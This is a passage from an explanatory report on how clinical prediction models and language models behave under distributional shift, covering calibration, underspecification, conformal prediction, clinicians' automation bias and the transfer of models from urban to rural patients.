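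Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant chosen on held-out cases. With a constant of 2, the 99.8% risk at x = 200 falls to 95%, but the risk at x = 400 is still above 99.9%. Hein and colleagues point out that such adjustments cannot identify the distant cases, and neither can rejecting low-confidence predictions, because the model's confidence in the distant cases is high.

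Some other designs become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network scores a case by its closeness to the training cases, so it gives every class about the same probability when a case is far from all of them. For sepsis, that would mean a risk of about 50%, which is a poor estimate but an obvious warning. Hein and colleagues also made ordinary networks less confident by training them to give equal probabilities on images of noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to a network can prevent arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. Confidence far from the data therefore depends partly on design, though both remedies concern inputs much stranger than most hospital patients.

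### Models that are equally good until they move

Training data often don't determine which of many models is right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training setting. These models may rely on different features and so behave differently in other settings. Which one a hospital gets can depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the starting point of training.

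The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed in the last stage of training. They then tested the models on a type of camera that was not in the training data. AUROC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but the small sample would not easily explain the difference in variability.

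Their study of hospital records is closer to the sepsis example. The researchers used data on 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train 15 models that predict acute kidney injury, with five seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 scored almost the same on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of each patient's data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. The changes to the data did remove some medical information, since kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the removed tests are partly informative, but a model that relied mainly on the state of the kidneys should have been affected less.

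Underspecification differs from the shortcut in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, where recognising the hospital improved the score on the combined test. The kidney models gained nothing from relying on the time of day. When D'Amour and colleagues removed it from the model's inputs in a preliminary experiment, the ordinary test score stayed the same. Developers may therefore be able to remove such a dependence without lowering that score. For a buyer, a good test score, or even a good result from a sister model at another hospital, is weak evidence about the model on offer.

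Underspecification also suggests detecting unfamiliar cases by training several models and checking whether they agree. Pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 24.5% of standard photographs and on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

### Does measured uncertainty rise when it should?

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distributional shift. One of its measures was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. On photographs blurred or distorted in 80 ways, calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but not on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles, which average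 several separately trained networks, held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. With most methods, classifiers of handwritten digits still gave confident answers when shown pictures that were not digits.

The specific networks tested in these studies are now dated. *Trust Issues* (2020) similarly found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably identify unfamiliar cases in tables of patient data. More recent findings are mixed.

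Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built an ensemble of five networks that estimates whether a lump in the thyroid is cancerous. It refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the average probability is neither high nor low. They developed it on 5,000 images and then tested it, unchanged, on 614 images from another dataset:

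| | Original dataset | Outside dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Share referred to a radiologist | 31% | 84% |

The ensemble became much less decisive on unfamiliar images, as it should. But it referred five images in six, which saves little work, and its probabilities were off by 19 percentage points on average. Some of this calibration error probably comes from prevalence shift, because 71.5% of the original images showed cancer, compared with only 38.4% of the outside images.

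Conformal prediction is a popular alternative that gives a set of answers instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer runs the model on held-out cases and finds the cut-off at which the model gave 90% of the correct answers at least that probability. For a new patient, the set includes every answer that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3 and the predicted risk of sepsis is 60%, the set contains both "sepsis" and "no sepsis", which marks the case as unclear. If the predicted risk is 99.8%, the set contains only "sepsis".

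The method takes its uncertainty from the model's probabilities, so it inherits their errors. The guarantee holds only if the new patients come from the same distribution as the held-out cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in prevalence alone can break it. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. If 10% of patients are sick, the overall rate is 90.5%, and the method appears to work. If 40% are sick, the overall rate falls to 77%, even though the rate within each group is the same.

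The largest failures come from severe tests. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. The AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58. The conformal sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. They did so for 80% to 98% of the patients in India, but for only 21% to 25% of the patients in Boston.

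The logistic regression gave every Boston patient a one-answer set, which indicates no doubt, but only 23.7% of those answers were right. The same percentage of Boston patients had the disease, so the model had probably labelled everyone as ill. Eniolade calls this a stress test, and it is an extreme one, with few patients, a large change in prevalence and 7 of the 24 inputs unavailable in Boston. It shows how conformal prediction can fail but is a poor guide to how often it does.

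*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found similarly uneven results in tabular data affected by the Covid-19 pandemic. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer was near the 90% target in validation, but afterwards it ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks. The validation results did not indicate which tasks would fail.

Newer and larger image models may not all be overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current general-purpose models are underconfident on familiar images and better calibrated under shift than older ones. Adjusting their confidence on familiar data helped on that data, but it helped less as the shift grew and did harm in extreme cases. These results come from general images, and medical tests of models that combine images with text are less encouraging. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026)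 tested general-purpose models on three sets of questions about medical images and found that average confidence exceeded accuracy on all three. Larger models were no better. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which covers retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, proposes a training method that had the lowest calibration error in 10 of 12 familiar settings but was only competitive with other methods under shift. A hospital can't tell from a model's size or date whether it will be overconfident or underconfident.

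### Language models on unfamiliar questions

A language model can express confidence in two ways. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it can write that it is certain. The written statement is generated text, so it may not match those probabilities or the model's accuracy.

Some of the evidence on unfamiliar clinical questions concerns accuracy alone. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. The researchers asked six models to reason step by step through both versions. Every model did worse on the altered questions, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points:

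| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. This is probably part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also inherently harder, because the model has to rule out every remaining option instead of recognising a good one. Doctors might lose marks on them too, but the study had no human comparison. It also did not record confidence, so it can't show whether the models became less sure as they became less accurate.

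The two models designed for extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, and both are now old. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. These were ordinary exam questions, some from 2019, so the scores show wide medical knowledge but not how the models handle unfamiliar material. The size of the 2025 drops is not a reliable estimate for current models, but the method is still useful because a hospital can alter questions whose answers it knows and check whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

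### Forced answers and filled-in values

Most risk models return a number for any record they receive. Challen and colleagues call it an unsafe failure mode when a system makes a prediction despite having no confidence in it or too little information. They recommend that the system withhold the prediction in those cases.

To withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients, a model needs a separate measure of how familiar each patient is. Dalal, Khaleghi Ardabili and Bonavia (2024), in *Time-Series Deep Learning and Conformal Prediction for Improved Sepsis Diagnosis*, gave a sepsis model an "I don't know" option. Their system compares each patient with a reference set of training cases and withholds the prediction if the patient looks too unusual. This made almost no difference to false alarms at the Boston hospital that supplied the training data. In records from over 200 other US hospitals,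 the system withheld a prediction for about 16% of patients, and false alarms fell by 57% in the version that predicts sepsis six hours ahead. Part of that fall is automatic, since a withheld prediction can't be a false alarm, and the outside records also defined sepsis differently. Still, the option had a much larger effect on the less familiar data, which the model's probabilities alone would not guarantee.

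Filling in missing inputs can hide the problem. A model usually needs a value for every input, so software fills the gaps, often with an average or the patient's last recorded value. In the blood-marker example, the model gives a risk of 1.8% if a missing result is stored as zero, and 27% if the software fills in the training average of 60. Neither figure is based on a measurement of the patient's blood, and a clinician who sees only the percentage can't tell that the test is missing.

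Filling in averages also makes an unusual patient look more typical. In the kidney study, Eniolade had to fill seven inputs for the Boston patients, including appetite and ankle swelling, with typical values from the Indian training data, so every Boston patient had the same entries for those inputs. These entries would look normal in a familiarity check run after this step, so the check should also count how many values were recorded rather than filled in.

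### Why clinicians accept the error

A wrong prediction does no harm if somebody catches it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Challen and colleagues describe a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors from a system that has generally been reliable, especially when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. Distributional shift can create this problem because staff may have learned to trust a model on ordinary patients, and its confidence does not fall when an unusual one arrives.

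Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each was asked to judge two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

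| | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations made no statistically significant difference to the harm from the biased model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To detect the bias, a clinician would have had to notice the odd location and realise what it meant. The error would also occur more often on a ward with more patients over 80.

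The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard one raised it. If these averages held in practice, a model that was biased for more than about a fifth of patients would lower accuracy overall. This estimate is rough because the study used written cases and strong, deliberate biases, and clinicians seeing real patients could gather more information.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product with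 a 30% error rate would soon lose its users' trust, so the figures probably overstate what happens in practice.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, which suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice.

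Trials with newer systems also find harm from wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a possible remedy. In it, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, and after a distributional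 shift they may all make the same mistake.

Clinicians do not always follow bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. In past records, its recommendations looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from 56.3%.

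The advice still influenced these physicians, who chose the exact recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase was not significantly different when the advice was poor. They avoided worse decisions because they tended to choose a slightly different dose or drug combination when the recommendation was weak. Such adjustments work when the advice is close to a good plan, as it often was here, but they would not help someone given the wrong diagnosis.

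It may also matter whether people make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made an initial assessment were reluctant to change it, whether the AI was right or wrong, and clear automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for this bias in real consultations and could not distinguish the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors did not copy the assessment wholesale, but the trial did not plant errors, so it can't show whether they would have caught one.

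In most of these experiments, clinicians saw a piece of advice and gave a judgement. A sepsis alert system gives staff much less to examine, because if the model puts the farmer's risk at 4%, no alert appears and nobody has a recommendation to question. Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in aviation and monitoring in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag.

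## How do models trained on urban patients perform on rural ones?

Researchers have rarely measured this directly. Where they have, predictions were usually somewhat worse for rural patients than for urban ones. But in one hospital network, a model trained in Phoenix, a city of 1.7 million people, did almost as well at a four-bed emergency department in a small Minnesota town as the model trained there.

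### Why a gap is likely

A rural hospital tends to differ from a city hospital in several of the ways described above at once. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) point out that rural populations can have a different mix of ages, illnesses and environmental exposures, and that a model developed on urban patients may have learned from few people like them. This difference in patient mix is covariate shift. Rural areas also have fewer general practitioners and specialists, so patients may get fewer tests and later diagnoses. A missing test result or a fever on arrival can then indicate a different risk than it does in a city, which is concept shift.

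An average can easily hide poor performance on rural patients. About 56 million Americans, or 18%, live in places that the federal Medicare agency classes as rural or borderline rural. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of urban patients and 74% of rural ones. It is then correct for about 87% of all patients, and a buyer who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that accuracy for rural patients is 13 points lower. Brown and Davis call this hidden stratification.

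Small hospitals often send their sickest patients to larger ones, especially after a serious injury or a stroke. This changes the mix of patients who stay, and it can make a correct model look wrong. Suppose 1,000 people come to a rural hospital with a serious infection and 50 of them die, 30 of them after a transfer to the city. If the rural hospital records those 30 as discharged alive, its data will show only 20 deaths. A model that correctly puts the average risk of death at 5% will then appear to overestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

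Training data also come from few places. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) describes a survey of five years of published studies that trained deep learning systems for diagnosis. Among the US studies whose patients the researchers could locate, 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used data from those states alone. Thirty-four states supplied no patients.

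This is only indirect evidence about rural patients. The researchers counted states, and all three dominant states have rural counties, so some of the patients may well have been rural. They also didn't measure whether the systems did worse elsewhere. Still, the survey implies that a hospital in most US states would have been using such a system on patients from a state missing from its training data.

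### How little has been measured

Brown and Davis searched three research databases for original studies of AI in rural US health care, from January 2010 to April 2025. They screened 2,601 titles and abstracts, read 228 papers in full and kept 26. Fourteen concerned predictive models, and 12 described data systems and other research infrastructure. None concerned generative AI, such as large language models. Brown and Davis also found no studies that brought AI for reading X-rays or tissue slides to rural US communities, even though such tools could help hospitals with few specialists.

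Only two of the 14 predictive studies compared urban and rural data directly. They did not always find a difference, but where a difference was statistically significant, the model did better on the urban population. Two others compared their rural results with figures published elsewhere. One predicted length of hospital stay after joint replacement, and the other predicted which injured patients would need a massive blood transfusion. Both found significant differences, but such comparisons can't separate the effect of a rural setting from other differences between the studies.

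The other studies provide little evidence about transfer. Only one of the 14 tested a model on patients from a different place, and two did not validate their models at all. Two were clinical trials, and both had trouble with adoption because money and technical resources were limited.

The review probably missed some relevant work because it accepted only studies that described their setting as rural. The emergency department study discussed below is not among the 26, perhaps because "rural" does not appear in its title or abstract. Brown and Davis also did not formally grade the quality of the studies. Their count shows fairly well how seldom researchers set out to study rural AI, but it somewhat understates how much evidence exists.

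Studies are also hard to compare because "rural" has several definitions. Brown and Davis list five measures:

| Measure | What it classifies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rural-Urban Continuum Codes | Counties | A scale from most urban to most rural |
| Rural-Urban Commuting Area codes | Census tracts, which are smaller than counties | Proximity to urban areas |
| Urban Influence Codes | Counties | A scale from most urban to most rural |
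| Population density | Any area | People per square mile |
| Eligibility for a federal rural health grant | Locations | Yes or no, with rurality as one factor |

Under a common version of the continuum codes, the US has about 43 million rural residents, 13 million fewer than under the Medicare definition. Some studies relied instead on a clinic's status as a federally qualified health center, which indicates that it serves a disadvantaged community, but not necessarily a rural one. For those studies, Brown and Davis checked that the area had fewer than 500 people per square mile.

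Researchers must decide whether to classify patients by where they live or by where they are treated. A farmer who drives to a city hospital is rural by address but urban by hospital. Distance and delay affect the farmer either way, but rural laboratories and their equipment affect only people treated locally. A model could remain accurate under one of these differences but not the other.

Evidence is scarce partly because case numbers are small. Half of the 26 papers mention insufficient or unreliable data as an obstacle, and eight mention a lack of data science expertise. On the ward described earlier, which has 20 cases of sepsis a year, a model that catches 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That hospital would need several years of data to detect a moderate drop in sensitivity.

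### A referral centre's model in a small town

The most direct test of moving a model to a small hospital comes from the Mayo Clinic's network. In *Assessing the Generalizability of a Clinical Machine Learning Model*, Ryu, Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2022) built models to predict which emergency department patients would be admitted to hospital. They chose 47 inputs that staff would probably know within 15 minutes of a patient's arrival, including age, vital signs, the main symptom and whether the patient came by ambulance.

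The researchers had data from five emergency departments. The largest, in Rochester, Minnesota, has 76 beds and belongs to a referral centre that takes complicated cases from smaller hospitals. The smallest, in New Prague, Minnesota, has four beds and belongs to a critical-access hospital, a US category for small and mostly rural hospitals.

Ryu and colleagues trained one model at each site, using the same number of visits everywhere so that differences in the amount of data could not affect the comparison. They then tested each model at all five sites. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. These are the results for Rochester and New Prague:

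| Model trained at | AUROC at Rochester | AUROC at New Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Eau Claire, Wisconsin | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Austin, Minnesota | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| New Prague | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| All five sites | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The Rochester model scored 0.71 at New Prague, the lowest score for any pair of sites. New Prague's own model scored 0.82 there (0.79 in the paper's text). A hospital like New Prague that installed the Rochester model would therefore rank its patients noticeably less accurately than Rochester does.

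Rochester's role as a referral centre seems to explain this result better than city size does. Rochester has about 116,000 inhabitants, far fewer than Phoenix, yet the Phoenix model scored 0.81 at New Prague. Whether the patient had come from another hospital was among the ten most important inputs in the Rochester model, but not in New Prague's. A four-bed department presumably sends patients to other hospitals more often than it receives them. Staff also decide whom to admit, and a patient whom Rochester would admit might be transferred from New Prague to a larger hospital. Ryu and colleagues also point to differences in patients' complexity and in what each department can do, but they did not test these explanations.

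The New Prague figures are imprecise. The test there used 411 visits, of which roughly 86 ended in admission. The paper gives each AUROC at New Prague a standard deviation of about 0.001, but this only describes how much leaving out a single visit changes the result. By a standard formula, the margin of error for the 0.71 is about 0.07 in either direction. The gap between the Rochester and New Prague models is probably real, but the test can't show whether the Phoenix model performs better or worse than the local one.

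In some ways this was an easy transfer. The five departments belong to one organisation, which had already done a lot of work to make their data consistent, so differences in measurement and coding were probably smaller than they would be for a model bought from outside. New Prague also had the highest median household income of the five, about $78,000.

The study does not report calibration, and the Rochester model's predicted risks may have been less accurate than its ranking of patients. In the study, 35% of Rochester's patients were admitted, compared with 21% of New Prague's. If the two sites differed only in their admission rates, the correction for prevalence shift described earlier would lower a predicted risk of 50% to about 33%.

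The model trained on all five sites did better at New Prague than New Prague's own model, although it was also trained on five times as many visits. The network has since put an admission model into use. *Real World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction AI Model*, by Ryu, Hinton and colleagues, reports no evidence of drift across a diverse group of emergency departments. A model can therefore transfer well to small hospitals, at least when its developers and the hospitals share an organisation and a data system.

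### More missed patients in rural Indiana

A model can also rank rural patients as well as urban ones and still miss more of those who need care. Kasturi, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting COVID-19–Related Health Care Resource Utilization Across a Statewide Patient Population*, trained two models to predict which people with Covid-19 would need hospital care. One covered the first week after diagnosis and the other the first six weeks. The data came from 96,026 people across Indiana, of whom 80% lived in urban areas and 18% in rural ones. The researchers held back a fifth of the records and compared the models' performance on urban and rural residents:

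| | First-week model | Six-week model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Higher for urban residents | Higher for urban residents |
| Specificity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Positive predictive value | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| AUROC | No significant difference | Higher for urban residents |

The paper's main tables give only the direction of these differences, so the gaps may be small. They matter more because sensitivity was already low. Both models caught only about 52% of the people who went to hospital. (The abstract puts sensitivity at around 90%, but the results table and the discussion both give the lower figure.)

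Prevalence shift can't explain the first-week result, because 19.3% of urban residents and 19.4% of rural residents went to hospital in that time. A more likely explanation is that rural patients' records contained less information. The models relied on past diagnoses, visits and medication, and someone who lives far from a doctor may have few of these on record. Suppose this made the predicted odds a third too low for every rural patient. The AUROC among rural patients would not change, but someone whose predicted risk should have been 55% would get 45% and fall below a threshold of 50%. Kasturi and colleagues did not test this explanation and say more work is needed to find the causes.

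The study may understate the rural performance gap for a model trained only on urban patients. Rural residents supplied nearly a fifth of the study's data, and the possible inputs included whether a person's address was urban or rural. The researchers also excluded everyone whose only record in the statewide network was a positive Covid-19 test. This was sensible, since many of these people lived in other states and the models had no other data on them. But if sparse records cause the gap, the exclusion removed the people most likely to be affected.

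### Cardiac arrest outside German cities

Germany provides a clearer example of a model that ranks patients well but gets their risks wrong. *Spatial heterogeneity in risk-adjusted return of spontaneous circulation* (Lee, Bender and colleagues, 2026) studied 145,780 adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. It used an established model, RACA, which predicts whether a patient will regain a pulse for more than 20 seconds. The model's eight inputs include age, heart rhythm, the suspected cause and the ambulance's response time. Registries use RACA to compare ambulance services by checking whether each service's patients regain a pulse more or less often than predicted.

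The researchers refitted the model on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The refitted model overestimated the chance of recovery outside cities and underestimated it for some patients in cities. The researchers then added one input for whether the arrest happened in a city of at least 500,000 people, a smaller city or anywhere else. With this input, predictions outside cities closely matched actual outcomes.

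The AUROC rose only from 0.735 to 0.737. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.202 for both models. Comparing the models on these overall measures would suggest that location was unimportant.

The new model's equation explains why. Compared with an otherwise identical patient in a large city, a patient outside the cities has a logit that is 0.18 lower:

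odds outside cities = odds in a large city × e^(−0.18) = odds in a large city × 0.84

A patient with a 50% chance of recovery in a large city therefore has a 46% chance outside the cities, and a 20% chance becomes 17%. Since the same factor applies to every patient outside the cities, it does not change their order. It can affect the AUROC only through comparisons between patients from different kinds of area, and a shift this small seldom reverses those. The original model did not distinguish between areas, so it probably overestimated recovery outside the cities by slightly less than these differences.

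Patients in different areas differed little in age, heart rhythm and cause of arrest, yet 42.1% of those outside cities regained a pulse, compared with 45.1% in large cities and 46.5% in smaller ones. This is concept shift, because patients with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of regaining a pulse in different areas. Ambulance delay seems unlikely to explain the gap, since the median response time was only a minute longer outside cities than in large ones, and response time had almost no weight in the model. Lee and colleagues suggest differences in how dispatchers handle calls, whether they coach callers through resuscitation and how communities organise volunteers, but the registry data did not allow them to test these explanations.

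The "outside cities" group also includes towns and suburbs, because the registry did not locate cases precisely enough to separate them from rural areas. If the problem is worst in remote places, the group's average will understate it there. Like the Indiana study, this one trained its model on patients from every kind of area, so it does not show how a model trained only on urban patients would perform.

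The extra input improves predictions of a patient's chances, but its use in judging ambulance services is more debatable. Lee and colleagues reasonably want to avoid blaming a service for circumstances it can't control. But if patients outside cities do worse partly because the service there is worse, a model that predicts fewer recoveries among them will hide that difference in service.

In both Indiana and Germany, the models probably underestimated the risk to patients outside the cities. In Indiana they missed more of the people who would need a hospital, and in Germany they predicted too many recoveries. Two studies are not enough to establish a rule, but underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it for someone like the farmer, whose predicted risk of 4% would be too low.

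### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Studies outside the US and Europe mostly test AI in community clinics without comparing rural patients with urban ones. The best-known case is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system against human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. For disease that needs a referral, the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the graders.

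Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's deep learning system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). According to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse described screening only 10 patients in two hours.

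In these cases the system made no prediction because the image was poor, which is what Challen and colleagues recommend. But anyone whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The same rejection rate would be harder on rural patients if they had further to travel. The study did not compare rural with urban clinics, though, so we can't tell from it whether rural clinics had more rejected images.

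Later results were better. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, list a 2022 study that followed the system in real time during Thai screening and found a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. Brant and colleagues evaluated the system in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it had screened about 600,000 people. They randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites, and 38% of these patients came from rural sites. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%.

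The paper gives no separate result for rural patients, but its figures suggest that a large gap in sensitivity is unlikely. The system graded only four patients with severe disease too low. If 38% of the severe cases were rural and all four errors were among them, rural sensitivity would still be about 92%. The system still referred all four patients to a specialist, because it had graded their disease as moderate.

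Two things made this test easier. The developers had trained the system partly on images from Indian hospitals, so the shift was smaller than it would be for a model trained only on images from other countries. The evaluation also counted only images on which three specialists agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

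The system still could not grade 20.9% of images for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the specialists, so at least one in 13 of all images was rejected by the system but readable by a specialist. It rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. A rural area with an older population would therefore probably have more patients who need a second appointment, even if the system's grades were equally accurate there.

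A different retinal system transferred badly. Its developers built it on images taken through dilated pupils, which give a clearer view of the retina. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested it on 11,199 people with diabetes in 20 regions of India. Field workers with little training went from house to house with handheld cameras and did not dilate pupils. The system detected 62.7% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged needed one.

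The contrast with Tamil Nadu suggests that how staff take the pictures can matter more than where the patients live. In Tamil Nadu, staff first photographed the eye without dilation, then dilated the pupil if none of the pictures were good enough. The house-to-house study differed in the camera, who operated it, the state of the pupil and the AI system, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A screening programme could change most of these factors.

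For other uses of AI, researchers have often not tested models on community patients at all. *Diagnostic accuracy of convolutional neural networks in classifying hepatic steatosis* (Jagadeesh, Aramrat et al., 2025) reviewed 17 studies of AI that detects fatty liver disease in ultrasound images, and 16 of them used patients from hospitals or outpatient clinics. In 12 studies, someone with radiology training would have had to take or select the images, so a village clinic without a radiologist could not have used the system even if its predictions were accurate.

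Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model on villagers in the Indian state of Telangana, using a simple scan that a health worker could learn to do. The AUROC for moderate to severe disease was 0.90. This is encouraging for rural screening, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on city patients would work in villages, because this one was trained on people from the same villages. The test group had only 66 people, so the true AUROC could plausibly be as low as 0.75.

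### Language models and a patient's address

A language model may treat patients differently if a question mentions where they live. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. They described two ten-year-olds, one urban and one rural but otherwise identical, and asked which was more likely to develop obesity. They then asked again after giving both children the same risk factor, such as a daily diet of ultra-processed food. They did this for six topics, including diet, sleep and family history. They asked each model every question three times and took the most common answer.

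When one child was rural and the other urban, the models' answers changed in 22 of 42 comparisons (52.4%) once both children had the risk factor. For example, a model might first pick the rural child and then rate the two children as equal. When the children differed in family income instead, the answers changed significantly less often, in 19.0% of comparisons.

The 52.4% measures changed answers, which are not necessarily errors. A change would be reasonable if a risk factor mattered more in one setting than in the other, as it might. Some changes may be random, since the models' scores on other questions in the study often varied between repetitions. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the urban-rural answer would have changed if they had asked the same question again.

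The models also disagreed with one another. When both children had the risk factor, Claude and Qwen picked the rural child as at higher risk on all six topics, while DeepSeek picked the urban child on four. The paper's results don't fit its abstract, which describes a split between Western models that picked the rural child and Chinese models that picked the urban one. Qwen is Chinese, and ChatGPT picked the rural child on only three topics.

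When the researchers asked about a child without mentioning any background, no more than 22% of any model's answers mentioned that risk varies with sex, ethnicity, income or location. A parent in a remote area who didn't say where the family lived would probably get advice for a generic child.

The study covered a single condition and used only fictional children and questions in English, so it provides no evidence on how often language models are wrong about real rural patients. Measuring that would require cases with known outcomes from rural clinics, and urban cases of similar difficulty to compare them with.

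## What happens when a model moves between long-term care and acute care?

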